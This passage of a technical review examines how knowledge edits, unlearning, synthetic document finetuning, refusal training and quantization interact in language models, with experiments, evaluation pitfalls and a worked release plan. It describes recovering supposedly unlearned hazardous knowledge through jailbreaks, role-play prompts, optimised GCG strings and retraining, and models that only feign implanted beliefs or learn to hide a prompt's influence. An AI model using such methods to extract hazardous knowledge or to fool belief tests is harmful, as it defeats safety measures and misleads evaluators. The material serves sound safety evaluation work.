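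Training order can also affect how well refusals survive ordinary later training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), placing safety text at the end of pretraining didn't make a model refuse more after supervised fine-tuning, but the model then lost far less of its refusal behaviour under the same DPO training. Reinforcement learning produced the same pattern. However, the model also refused more harmless requests. The paper recommends that developers report what a model was trained on last, because its test scores don't reveal this difference.

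### Superficial and deep forgetting

Training order can also determine whether unlearning removes an answer or only one way of wording it. Yu and colleagues call forgetting superficial if it suppresses a single phrasing and deep if it also suppresses paraphrases. They tested this on Llama 3.2 3B with 40 unsafe prompts, each with a refusal, R, and two differently worded compliant replies, C and U. They trained one copy of the model on R, C and U in each of the six possible orders, then used gradient ascent to unlearn only U.

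| Training order | Result of unlearning U |
|---|---|
| R, C, U | Superficial |
| C, R, U | Superficial |
| R, U, C | Superficial |
| C, U, R | Superficial |
| U, C, R | Deep |
| U, R, C | Deep |

Only U became less likely in the four superficial cases, but in the two deep cases C did too, and both ended up less likely than the refusal. Forgetting was deep only when the model had learned U first. How recently it had learned C doesn't explain this, because C came last in both a deep case (U, R, C) and a superficial one (R, U, C).

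The difference appeared after about five passes of unlearning and was clear after ten, so a developer who stopped early could have missed it. The experiment used 40 prompts and one small model, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere. Still, a developer who tests only the wording in the forget set could easily mistake superficial forgetting for success.

Unlearning also depends on how the model learned a fact. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, taught models the same facts about invented people in different formats. Gradient ascent and a method based on subtracting weight changes both worked better when the models had seen each fact in several wordings. Unlearning was harder when the training text mixed facts to forget with facts to keep, as an ordinary biography would.

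### What this means for an unlearning recipe

Unlearning settings that work on one checkpoint may fail on another trained on the same data in a different order. If a developer tuned gradient ascent on the copy of Llama 3.1 8B that learned refusals first, then applied the same settings to the copy that learned them last, the drop in log probability would be only a fifth as large. The developer could not predict this from the model's name, size and list of training data, which are the same for both copies.

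This can easily happen when a developer adds an SDF stage or moves refusal training to a different point in the pipeline. The developer then needs to retest the unlearning settings, even if the unlearning step hasn't changed.

Comparisons between unlearning methods also depend on training order. In Qwen2.5 14B, gradient ascent produced more forgetting than SimNPO when the refusals came third, but less when they came last. In a web summary of Princeton Language and Intelligence's *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, the team calls it unfair to compare unlearning methods without considering the training order.

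Random variation is unlikely to explain all of the differences between training orders. Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment with four random seeds on Qwen2.5 1.5B, and the results for each order were consistent across seeds during the first few unlearning steps. They varied more as unlearning continued, so small random differences can also grow. The team lacked the resources to repeat the runs on the larger models.

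### Methods that use more than the forget set

The theorem doesn't cover RMU or gradient difference because they also use a retain set. The proof covers only gradient ascent, and the evidence for NPO and SimNPO is experimental. Yu and colleagues conclude that a method can have at most two of three properties: using only the forget set, not depending on training history, and achieving retrain equivalence.

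Every method that uses only the trained model and the forget set faces a more general obstacle, because ordinary training can discard information that unlearning needs. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) gives the example of a program that learns a threshold by storing the smallest positive example. One dataset has positive examples at 3 and 7, and another has them at 3 and 50, so both produce a threshold of 3. After the 3 is deleted, the correct thresholds are 7 and 50, but the unlearning method receives the same input in both cases and can't determine which is correct.

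Radić and colleagues calculate how much a model would have to store to avoid this. With a thousand examples drawn from a million possible values, the threshold carries about 10 bits of information about the data. To support any deletion of up to 100 examples, the model must store on the order of 100 times as much information. These results concern simple learners, and a large language model memorises far more of its training data.

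Adding a retain set doesn't guarantee success either. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, tested gradient ascent on image classifiers, with and without training steps on retained data, and compared the results with 100 retrained models. Most runs either barely changed the model or broke it.

They attribute this to the overlap between the forget set and the retain set. If the forget set is a random sample, a retrained model will still get most of it right, just as it gets most new examples right. With 1,000 forgotten examples, the chance that its accuracy on them differs from its accuracy on new data by 5 percentage points or more is at most about 1.3%. Pushing accuracy on the forget set far below accuracy on new data therefore moves the model away from the retrained one. They show that in logistic regression, combining gradient ascent and descent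 can leave a model further from the retrained one than it was at the start.

A developer who has kept earlier checkpoints can use the training history instead of ignoring it. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, take a checkpoint $\theta_0$ from before the model saw the forget set and fine-tune it on that set to get $\theta_1$. They then subtract the resulting change from the final model $\theta_D$:

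$$\theta_{\text{unlearn}}=\theta_D-\alpha(\theta_1-\theta_0)$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. On TOFU and RESTOR, the correction brought models closer to the behaviour of retrained models than existing methods did. Recent checkpoints worked best, but even one from hundreds of billions of tokens earlier could help. For hazardous knowledge spread throughout pretraining, there may be no useful checkpoint from before the model learned it.

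Matching a retrained model matters less in safety work, because that model may still know the dangerous material from other documents. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) proposes "untraining" for removing the influence of particular examples and "unlearning" only for removing everything the model learned about a concept. A developer pursuing unlearning in this sense still needs to know how much a method will remove and whether the removal covers paraphrases. Both varied with training order in these experiments.

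Yu and colleagues chose to unlearn refusals because refusal training is a realistic, distinct stage, not to study safety. Refusals are short, repetitive and newly learned, unlike a body of biology knowledge, and Mushtaq and colleagues found that unlearning them can weaken refusals on other subjects. Nobody has yet repeated the stage-order experiment with hazardous knowledge or with RMU.

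## Tests that reveal interference

Suppose a developer applies knowledge editing, unlearning and refusal training to a model, which then fails to answer a question about a dangerous virus. The model may have lost the knowledge, kept it but stopped producing it (suppression), learned a false answer, or refused. A test that only marks replies right or wrong scores all four cases the same, but only the first leaves nothing for an attacker to recover.

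### The models to compare

Since retraining from scratch is infeasible for modern language models, unlearning studies rely on substitutes, as *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) points out. Measuring interference takes a different and much cheaper comparison. For an edit and refusal training, a developer would test:

- the original model
- one model with only the edit, and one with only the refusal training
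- two models with both, one for each order
- a control model with the edit followed by an equal amount of irrelevant training

The control is easy to overlook, but without it a developer can't tell whether the refusals damaged the edit or whether any further training would have done so. Let $s_E$ be edit success just after the edit, $s_{ER}$ the same score after refusal training, and $s_{EC}$ the score after the irrelevant training. Then

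$$s_E-s_{ER}=(s_E-s_{EC})+(s_{EC}-s_{ER})$$

The difference $s_E-s_{EC}$ is the drop caused by training of any kind, and $s_{EC}-s_{ER}$ is the extra drop caused by the refusals. Suppose 95% of edits work at first, 70% work after refusal training, and 75% work after equally long training on cooking questions. Then training of any kind accounts for 20 of the 25 percentage points lost, and the developer would do better to shorten the training than to rewrite the refusals.

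The control should match the real training in number of steps, learning rate, layers, and the length and format of its text. For unlearning, it could apply the same loss to harmless text, such as invented biographies. Testing the reverse order requires a separate control, in which the irrelevant training comes before the edit. Testing three interventions in every combination and order requires 16 models, including the original but not controls or repeat runs, so few developers will test them all.

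Update-Matched Unlearning (UMU), the defence against relearning described earlier, supplies only part of such a control. It applies the same recorded weight change to the defended model and an undefended copy, so any remaining difference between them comes from the defence. But Li, Tao and colleagues use this pair to train the model, not to test it, and they record the weight change while a model relearns the forgotten answers instead of during irrelevant training.

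Their tests come closer because they also train each model on unrelated tasks and keep checking the forgotten answers. Training on news classification raised the score on those answers from 19.3 to 22.2 in a model unlearned with gradient difference. The unrelated tasks also revealed defences that resist relearning only by making a model bad at learning in general.

### How refusals distort other scores

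Slocum and colleagues implanted false events dated after the model's knowledge cutoff, the point where its training data end. On open-ended questions about these events, the original model refused about 50% of the time, saying the event was too recent for it to know about. The SDF model refused about 20% of the time. Because of these refusals, they counted only the questions each model answered.

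That is a reasonable way to find out what a model says when it does answer. But refusal training changes which questions a model answers, and this can make the score rise when the model is actually using the implanted fact less. The numbers below are invented. They describe 100 questions about a false claim that a developer has implanted about a virus:

| | Before refusal training | After refusal training |
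|---|---|---|
| Gives the false version | 72 | 18 |
| Gives the true version | 18 | 2 |
| Refuses | 10 | 80 |
| Belief rate, answered questions only | 72/90 = 80% | 18/20 = 90% |
| Belief rate, all questions | 72% | 18% |

Counting only the answered questions, refusal training seems to have strengthened the belief. Counting all of them, it seems to have destroyed most of it. In fact the data support neither conclusion, because nobody knows what the model would have said in place of the 80 refusals. If $F$ of $N$ replies give the false version and $R$ are refusals, the true belief rate $b$ can be anywhere in the range

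$$\frac{F}{N}\le b\le\frac{F+R}{N}$$

The range is 72–82% before refusal training and 18–98% after it. Testers could narrow it by getting the missing answers through a jailbreak, a related task that the model doesn't refuse, or a multiple-choice test in which they compare the probabilities the model assigns to the answer letters. If the model favours the false version on 76 questions before refusal training and on 75 after it, the belief has probably survived.

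In the real experiment, refusals mean that the original model's result could lie anywhere within a 50-point range, and the SDF model's within a 20-point range. The drop in refusals is itself a sign that the documents had an effect, since they gave the model something to say about events it would otherwise have declined to discuss.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* instead divides by all the questions, so every model has the same denominator. This makes models easier to compare, but it counts a refusal as disbelief. A developer who combines an edit with refusal training should report both rates and the number of refusals.

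### How deep a belief goes

Belief depth is how much an implanted fact behaves like the model's own knowledge. Slocum and colleagues test whether the model uses the fact in related tasks (generality), whether it keeps to the fact when challenged (robustness), and whether its hidden states represent the fact as true. They tried to implant 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B using SDF, AlphaEdit and a system prompt, which they chose as the most convincing of 20 drafts.

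AlphaEdit mostly failed the tests of generality, but prompting did about as well on them as SDF for most facts. A model can therefore use a false fact throughout a task just because the fact is in its prompt.

To test robustness, Slocum and colleagues told the models that some of their training had been false, asked them to find errors in a text that assumed the implanted fact, and had another model argue against the fact over four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, and AlphaEdit's edits failed too. SDF models mostly kept the claim unless it was absurd, and some tried to persuade the other model. Letting a reasoning model think for up to about 1,200 tokens made little difference.

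Slocum and colleagues also told a model to pretend that the false fact was true. The model did well on open-ended and multiple-choice questions, but its score fell when they told it to scrutinise its own reasoning. An open-ended question alone therefore can't show whether a model believes a fact or is only acting. The harder test is not conclusive either, because a model given a better-worded instruction to pretend might pass it too.

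For the hidden states, they used linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a hidden state $h$ and computes

$$p(\text{true})=\sigma(w^{\top}h+b)$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The standard probe learned from 200 general-knowledge questions with true and false answers. An implanted fact passed if the probe rated the false version true and the original version false. Both prompting and SDF passed for most facts, apart from the absurd ones. Since prompted models abandon the same claims under pressure, passing this probe is weak evidence of belief.

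A stricter version, the adversarial probe, is also trained on implanted facts. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and included another 20 that they had not implanted. They trained the probe on 59 of the 60 topics at a time and tested it on the remaining one. It detected most of the false facts and missed only SDF facts about recent events, including all of those set after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five set before it.

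However, the probe flagging an implanted fact doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and the probe may have detected this difference. True facts implanted in the same way were meant to control for such clues.

Probes are useful after refusal training because the tester supplies the statement and the model doesn't have to reply. They are probably less useful after RMU, which is designed to scramble hidden states on the unlearned subject. A probe's failure there may have nothing to do with what the model believes.

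*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* adds another internal test, the Jacobian lens, which translates hidden states in the middle layers into words. The researchers measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" came up. These words came up often when the original model processed a false claim. In SDF models, they still came up for other false claims, but not for the one in the model's training documents.

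The same study shows how training can make a test unreliable. Its main method trains a single model to accept any fact placed in its prompt, and a reply that names the prompt as its source counts as a failure. Reinforcement learning against such replies raised the belief rate, but the paper warns that the model may only have learned not to mention the prompt. Developers should therefore keep some belief tests out of training.

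A belief test should also include facts that the edit was not supposed to change, which the LessWrong post *what happens when you train models on false facts* calls control beliefs. After SDF, a model with 3 billion parameters updated related beliefs in the expected direction, but its control beliefs changed too. An 8-billion-parameter model had more stable control beliefs but didn't always update the related ones.

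### Training a model to spot its own falsehoods

Questions and debates work only if the model shows what it knows. A capable model that recognises a test could act out a belief it doesn't hold. Fabien Roger, an Anthropic researcher who co-wrote the original SDF post, proposed a stricter test in the discussion of that post:

1. Implant 100 false facts.
2. Train the model to tell true facts from false ones, using 50 of the implanted facts.
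3. Test whether it can do the same for the other 50.

If the model does no better than chance on the second 50, it probably has no usable record of which claims are false. If it does well, it never fully believed the implanted facts. Roger reasons that training on examples of the same kind is a very efficient way to make a model really try, so the result doesn't depend on its willingness to cooperate. Roger thought the models in the SDF post would not pass.

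Roger's test needs true facts implanted through the same kind of documents, or the model might only learn to recognise the documents' style. A model could also infer that an absurd claim is false from other facts it has learned, so a failure is more informative for plausible claims. The closest published result comes from the adversarial probe. The probe uses only a single direction in the hidden states, whereas training the whole model can use anything in the weights, so an implanted fact that the probe does not detect could still fail Roger's test.

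The method should also work on models that refuse. The second step trains the model to answer "true" or "false" about sensitive subjects, which removes the refusals that would otherwise hide its beliefs. The tester would do this on a copy of the model and then discard it.

Roger had already used a similar split for unlearning. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts and tested them on the others, the set $V$. They compared the result with the original model after the same retraining:

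$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy on }V\text{ of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy on }V\text{ of the original model after retraining}}$$

After unlearning with any of the methods tested, the model could recover close to its original accuracy on knowledge from pretraining. The paper concludes that unlearning had hidden most of the information instead of removing it.

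### When a test teaches the answers

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, object that retraining may teach a model the answers it is supposed to be recovering. They used Phi-1.5, a small model released before the TOFU benchmark, so it could not have known the benchmark's invented authors. They trained it on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about some of these authors and tested it on questions about the others. Its accuracy improved significantly, even though facts about one author should not help it answer questions about another, so the questions must contain patterns that help a model guess.

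A recovery rate can therefore be high when nothing was left to recover. The remedy is a third model that never had the knowledge and receives the same retraining. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after retraining the original model scores 80%, the unlearned model 50% and the third model 45%. The recovery rate is 50/80, or about 63%. If one subtracts what the retraining taught, it is

$$\frac{50-45}{80-45}\approx 14\%$$

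Such a model is easy to make for TOFU, and Yoon, Hong and colleagues used one in their relearning experiments. For weapons knowledge, the models that *Deep Ignorance* trained on filtered data are probably the closest substitute.

This objection doesn't explain every recovery. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment in which RMU lowered a model's WMDP biology score from 64.4% to 29.9%. Training on five retain-set examples, too few to teach a model that much biology, then raised the score to 62.4%.

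Feng and colleagues suspect that optimised prompts can leak answers too. In earlier work, researchers used Enhanced GCG, a version of the GCG search, to find a string of 100 tokens that gets an unlearned model to answer. They optimised the string on fewer than ten questions, and the model then reached nearly 55% on about 1,300 biology questions. Specifying that many correct answers takes roughly

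$$1300\times\log_2 4\times 0.55\approx 1430\ \text{bits}$$

while 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry about 1,500 bits. The string is therefore long enough, in principle, to contain the answers.

To test this, they trained a small Llama model on the WMDP biology questions until it had memorised them, then used it to optimise a string on seven of the questions. Putting the string in front of the questions raised the original model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%. They concluded that a prompt can inject knowledge. That may be right, but the original model had not unlearned anything, so the string may just have helped it use what it already knew.

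Results also depend on the answer format. With an Enhanced GCG string, an unlearned model scored 53.9% when testers compared the probabilities of the four answer letters, but 26.3% when they judged the text it wrote. In another test, Feng and colleagues searched for short strings that would make Zephyr-7B answer correctly, using the original model, a version unlearned with RMU and another unlearned with NPO. When the model only had to prefer the right letter to the other three, the search worked almost as often on the unlearned versions as on the original. When the model had to write out the answer, the search worked less often on the RMU version than on the original, but more often on the NPO version. NPO could therefore look like a modest success or a failure, depending on the format.

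Feng and colleagues recommend limiting how much information an attack may supply and reporting results in several formats. They also suggest testing for memorisation. If a short prompt makes the model reproduce, word for word, a longer passage it was meant to forget, the unlearning has failed, but if no such prompt is found, the result is inconclusive.

### When a low score hides what the model knows

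The opposite error is to conclude that knowledge is gone because a model doesn't offer it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?*, made Llama 3 8B unlearn facts about 30 well-known people and then questioned it about ten of them. They scored replies by the share of the correct answer's words that appeared in the right order. The original model scored 0.794.

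| Unlearning method | Plain questions | Role-play prompt | Related examples in the prompt | Altered hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" training | 0.456 | 0.805 | 0.804 | 0.525 |
| DPO toward invented answers | 0.588 | 0.610 | 0.673 | 0.488 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.274 | 0.157 | 0.024 | 0.538 |
| NPO | 0.869 | 0.861 | 0.812 | 0.941 |

The role-play prompt tells the model to act as an agent that obeys every instruction. It contains no facts about the people, so the model can't have learned the answers from it. "I don't know" training had therefore taught the model to refuse without removing the knowledge.

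The same prompt didn't help with gradient ascent, but altering the hidden states did. To alter them, Chen and colleagues add noise to the model's representation of the person's name, measure how the hidden states change, and feed the difference back in while the model answers. The contrast suggests that gradient ascent suppresses knowledge in a way that persuasion can't undo. But the alteration also raised the score for NPO, which had removed nothing, so part of the gain may come from the alteration itself. The main results don't include audited scores for the original model, which would settle this.

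A control would also help interpret the results for Phi-3, another small model, which Chen and colleagues describe as more resistant to their attacks. Its unlearned versions scored between 0.695 and 0.774 on plain questions, up from 0.629 before unlearning, so there was no loss for an attack to reverse.

Sampling many replies reveals more of what a model still knows. After "I don't know" training, Llama 3 scored an average of 0.441 across 50 random replies to each question, but the best reply to each question scored 0.922 on average. The best score matters because an attacker who can recognise a right answer needs only one. This measure also needs a control, because a model that knows nothing may produce the right words by chance once in 50 attempts.

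Reversing a question can also reveal knowledge that remains in a model after unlearning. Chen and colleagues asked a model that had unlearned Harry Potter who the headmaster of Hogwarts was, and it replied that there was no such character. When they asked who Albus Dumbledore was, it said he was the headmaster of Hogwarts. Asking in another language can have a similar effect. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that unlearning in one language doesn't necessarily carry over to others and can reinforce harmful content in them.

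Automatic scores can also be low when the reply still contains the correct answer. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) gives the example of an invented author who writes in English. After gradient ascent, the model's reply to a question about the author's language still contained the word "English", but the word-overlap score had fallen from 1.00 to 0.20 and the probability of the correct answer from 0.98 to 0.06.

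These audits are small. Chen and colleagues used 35 questions for Harry Potter and as few as 16 for TOFU, and they did not test hazardous knowledge such as that covered by WMDP. The audits are better evidence that a type of failure exists than of how common it is.

### Matching tests to failures

| Failure | Test that shows it | Test that can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| A refusal hides knowledge that unlearning should have removed | Role-play prompts, jailbreaks, probabilities of answer letters | Ordinary conversation |
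| Unlearning only suppressed the knowledge | Retraining on some forgotten facts and testing on others, compared with a model that never knew them | Direct questions just after unlearning |
| The attack itself supplies the answers | The same attack on a model that never had the knowledge | The attack on the unlearned model alone |
| The model states an edit but doesn't use it | Related tasks and estimates | Direct questions about the edited fact |
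| The model only plays along with an implanted fact | Challenges, adversarial probes, Roger's test | Open-ended questions, standard probes |
| Refusals make a belief look stronger or weaker | Both belief rates, with the number of refusals | Either belief rate alone |
| Some edits vanish while others start working | Edit flip ratio | Overall edit success |
| Any further training would have caused the same loss | A control with equal but irrelevant training | Scores before and after the second intervention |
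| A defence against relearning blocks all learning | Training on a new task | Relearning scores |
| An edit brings back hazardous knowledge | WMDP after the edit | MMLU |
| Refusals disappear on subjects nobody targeted | Separate refusal tests for each subject | MMLU, refusal tests on the targeted subject |

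## Steps and checks for a combined pipeline

Nobody appears to have published a tested procedure for combining knowledge edits, unlearning and refusal training, so a developer has to piece one together from experiments that each cover part of it. The plan below has four steps: decide what the model should do on each sensitive subject, choose an order, retest every earlier intervention after each change, and test the exact version that people will use. In the table, "direct" means researchers measured that combination, and "related" means they measured something similar.

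| Recommendation | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Remove contradictions between the training sets | Related: training for edits and unlearning together weakened edits more when both concerned the same people |
| Finish long training runs before unlearning | Direct for instruction data, none for refusal data |
| Finish them before making direct edits | Direct for instruction and task data, none for refusal data |
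| Do any SDF before refusal training | Related: SDF weakened refusals in one model, and implanted beliefs outlasted chat training in another |
| Choose RMU over gradient difference for an edited model | Direct, in small models |
| Retest refusals on every subject after unlearning | Related: the spillover studies unlearned refusals, not hazardous knowledge |
| Unlearn before compressing the model | Direct, though the size of the benefit depends on the methods |
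| Test the compressed version | Direct |

### Writing down the intended answers

For each sensitive subject, the developer chooses one of four behaviours: answer truly, answer falsely, decline, or not know. Some subjects need two entries, because the model may behave differently once someone gets past its refusals. Part of the list for a medical assistant might look like this:

| Subject | In normal use | After a jailbreak |
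|---|---|---|
| Current vaccine schedules | Answers truly, with the updated facts | Same |
| How vaccines work | Answers truly | Same |
| Making a virus more dangerous | Declines | Doesn't know |
| Making ricin | Declines | Answers falsely |

The developer then compares the training sets with this list and with each other. A forget set of virology papers probably contains ordinary vaccine facts that the model should keep. A refusal example about viruses may resemble a question that an edit is meant to answer. The retain set may include an old article with the outdated vaccine schedule, and gradient difference would then train the model to undo the edit. Deleting or rewriting a few documents takes much less work than repairing a model later.

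The retain set can also protect earlier edits and refusal training if it includes the edited facts in several wordings and refusals on many subjects. In experiments by Mushtaq and colleagues, adding refusals to the retain set prevented some but not all of the spillover.

### Choosing an order

Unlearning is the hardest step to place. Jin and colleagues found that later training tends to restore most of what a method like RMU removed. Unlearning late avoids this but may damage edits and refusals. The risk to edits looks smaller, at least with RMU, which left nearly all of them working, but nobody has measured the risk to refusals. Late unlearning is probably the better choice, provided the developer tests refusals afterwards.

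A developer could also unlearn early and repeat the unlearning at the end. This makes sense for a model that is already in use and receives regular updates, especially if the developer has saved the unlearning update and can add it again. For a new model, an early round has no obvious benefit because later training will mostly undo it.

A reasonable default is therefore:

1. SDF, if the developer uses it, followed by chat and refusal training
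2. Direct edits
3. Unlearning with RMU or a similarly precise method
4. Compression, which makes the model smaller and cheaper to run

Direct edits come before unlearning because a failed edit usually leaves a wrong or outdated fact, while failed unlearning can leave weapons knowledge in the model. If the developer unlearns with gradient difference, they should swap steps 2 and 3, because that method destroyed about half or more of the edits made before it. In that order, the edits should not use LoRA, which brought back most of the hazardous knowledge when applied after unlearning.

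Kolbeinsson and colleagues recommend a different order: compress early, then unlearn, and edit last. They base this partly on an experiment with three interventions on one model, which used MEMIT, RMU and Wanda. Wanda is a pruning method, meaning that it sets some of the weights to zero, in this case a quarter of them. They tried all six orders on the base and chat versions of Llama 3 8B:

| Order | Edit success, base | WMDP, base | Edit success, chat | WMDP, chat |
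|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prune, unlearn, edit | 99.2% | 30.8% | 86.7% | 31.5% |
| Prune, edit, unlearn | 95.9% | 31.3% | 99.1% | 34.7% |
| Edit, prune, unlearn | 99.5% | 27.6% | 94.6% | 27.0% |
| Edit, unlearn, prune | 99.5% | 28.0% | 91.5% | 27.4% |
| Unlearn, prune, edit | 93.0% | 28.2% | 86.0% | 26.4% |
| Unlearn, edit, prune | 94.7% | 28.2% | 74.8% | 26.3% |

These results don't support the paper's recommended order very well. The two orders that begin with pruning left more hazardous knowledge in both models than the other orders did. The recommended order also had lower edit success than either order that begins with editing, although its MMLU score was about two to three points higher. The advice in one of the paper's captions, to unlearn before compression, fits the table better.

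When pruning came last, edits survived better if the team made them before unlearning. This only weakly supports the default order. The 74.8% is strange because the same model scored 81.4% on rephrased versions of the questions, which should be harder. The 99.1% is identical to the published score for the chat model without any unlearning, so it may be a copying mistake. The experiment also left out refusal training, and nobody has run an equivalent one that includes it.

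### Retesting after each step

After each step, the developer should repeat the tests for every intervention, including those not yet applied. Tests run before an intervention provide the baseline for judging it. The developer should also save a copy of the model at each step, since returning to an earlier copy is often safer than repairing a damaged one. Any repair that changes the weights counts as a new step and needs the same tests.

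Most of these tests are quick enough to repeat, but retraining attacks take longer, so a developer might run them only after unlearning and again on the final version. As with belief tests, some questions should be kept out of all training and tuning, including repairs.

The number of questions limits how strict a release threshold can be. Suppose a model refuses all of $n$ harmful requests drawn at random. The highest failure rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95% level, is roughly

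$$\frac{3}{n}$$

With 300 requests and no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 1%. A developer who wants evidence that the rate is below 0.1% needs about 3,000 requests with no failures. This calculation covers only requests like those in the test, and a new jailbreak may succeed much more often.

### Testing the compressed model

Developers often compress a model just before release, and this can undo earlier work. Besides pruning, the main approach is quantization, which rounds the weights so that each takes up fewer bits, often 8 or 4 instead of 16. Kolbeinsson and colleagues tested two quantization methods. GPTQ rounds the weights column by column, while AWQ uses the model's activity on sample text to find the small share of weights where rounding would do the most harm. These are their results at 4 bits:

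| Intervention and measure | Uncompressed | GPTQ last | GPTQ first | AWQ last | AWQ first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning, edit success | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| LoRA, edit success | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| MEMIT, edit success | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| RMU, WMDP score | 29% | 27% | 45% | 29% | 27% |

The best order for edits depends on the quantization method. Edits worked better when made before GPTQ but after AWQ, except that the order hardly mattered for MEMIT. RMU worked well in either order with AWQ, but on a model already quantized with GPTQ it left the WMDP score at 45%, so unlearning before compression is safer.

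Most compressed models have to be decompressed before their weights can be changed, so when compression came first, the team compressed these models again after editing. Even edits made after compression therefore usually had to survive a second round of it. A developer who has the full-precision weights has little reason to compress twice.

Pruning also weakened edits, and heavier pruning weakened them more. When Wanda removed 45% of the weights after editing, edit success fell to 0.65 for finetuning and 0.37 for LoRA. MMLU is again a poor indicator of this damage. Quantizing the LoRA-edited model with GPTQ reduced its edit success by over 40% but lowered its MMLU score by only three points.

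Quantization has weakened other unlearning methods much more than it appears to have weakened RMU. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), models unlearned with methods that protect general ability retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget. After 4-bit quantization, the average rose to 83%.

*Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) explains this by the size of the rounding steps. With $N$ bits, the gap between neighbouring values is

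$$s=\frac{\max|W|}{2^{N-1}}$$

where $\max|W|$ is the largest weight in the matrix, ignoring its sign. If that weight is 0.8, the gap is 0.1 at 4 bits and 0.00625 at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning moves another weight from 0.32 to 0.335. At 4 bits, both values round to 0.3, so the change disappears. At 8 bits, they round to about 0.319 and 0.338, and most of the change survives. Methods that try hard to preserve general ability make small changes, which leaves them especially exposed. The paper proposes unlearning through LoRA as a remedy.

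RMU may have survived because it changes only a few layers and so moves their weights further, but Kolbeinsson and colleagues didn't test this. *KUDA* (2026), which also unlearns by changing a model's internal representations, reports that the unlearning lasted at both 8 and 4 bits, though the model lost some general ability at 4. A developer can't tell in advance which result a new combination will resemble, so a company that offers several compressed versions needs to test each one. A company that publishes its weights should also test the common 4-bit formats, because users will probably make them themselves.

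### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A company wants to release a medical assistant with 100 updated facts, no detailed knowledge of how to make viruses more dangerous, and reliable refusals. The company sets its thresholds before it starts. For refusals, it uses the worst score on any subject, since an average could hide a serious loss on one subject.

| Step | Edits that work | WMDP biology | Harmful requests refused, worst subject | Harmless requests refused | MMLU |
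|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Release threshold** | at least 90 | at most 32% | at least 95% | at most 8% | at least 65% |
| Original chat model | 3 | 66% | 72% | 3% | 68% |
| Refusal training | 3 | 66% | 98% | 6% | 68% |
| 100 direct edits | 97 | 66% | 98% | 6% | 68% |
| Unlearning | 95 | 29% | 84% | 5% | 66% |
| First repair: more refusal training | 78 | 47% | 98% | 9% | 66% |
| Second repair: new unlearning run | 95 | 30% | 97% | 6% | 66% |
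| 4-bit quantization | 92 | 31% | 97% | 6% | 65% |

Unlearning removes the hazardous knowledge and leaves the edits almost intact, but the model now refuses only 84% of harmful requests about toxins, a neighbouring subject. The team first tries the obvious repair, another round of refusal training. Refusals recover, but 17 edits stop working and much of the virology comes back. The kept share is

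$$\frac{66-47}{66-29}\approx 51\%$$

so the extra training has undone about half of the unlearning. The model also refuses too many harmless requests. If the team had repeated only the refusal test that failed, it would have missed all of this.

The team therefore goes back to the copy saved after the edits. It adds refusals about toxins and other neighbouring subjects to the retain set and runs unlearning again. This version passes every test, and so does the quantized version, although three more edits fail.

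If the team used 200 requests about toxins, the refusal score of 97% has a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points, so the true rate could be slightly below 95% even though the model passed. The team should test more requests or set a higher threshold. The edit score doesn't have the same sampling error because the team tested all 100 edits, but the model could still fail on other wordings of the questions.

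Finally, the team retrains a copy of the release model on part of the forget set and tests it on questions about the rest. Its WMDP score rises from 31% to 58%, while a model that never had the knowledge reaches only 35% after the same retraining. So most of the knowledge was probably still in the weights after unlearning. Unlearning may still add useful protection if the company keeps the weights private and doesn't let customers fine-tune the model. But if it plans to publish the weights, it shouldn't rely on this unlearning to stop a determined attacker, and may do better to train a model that never learns the material.

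### Keeping dangerous material out of training

*Deep Ignorance* tested this alternative by filtering biology text from the training data. The researchers used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 papers in the WMDP biology forget set. They then used a simple word search to keep every document with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the pretraining data. The two-stage version of the filter used a small classifier to select which of the rest to remove, while the stricter version removed all of the rest. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

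The filtered models performed as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated tasks. They also resisted attempts to teach them the missing biology for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens of relevant text. Safeguards added after training had typically failed within a few hundred steps. The models were far smaller than today's leading ones, and it is unclear how much the result depends on size.

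Filtering has a further advantage in a combined pipeline, because refusal training, edits and quantization can't restore knowledge that was never in the weights. Later training data also needs filtering, since it can still introduce that knowledge. Filtering doesn't correct outdated facts or teach refusals. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool. Circuit breaking helped against this, but no defence in the study withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with information in the prompt.

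Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, has published a large-scale test of a more limited version of this approach. It removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it announced in October 2026. NIST, the US standards agency, had published an evaluation of the previous model, Kimi K3, whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws). Removing the data could reduce the model's underlying ability to develop them.

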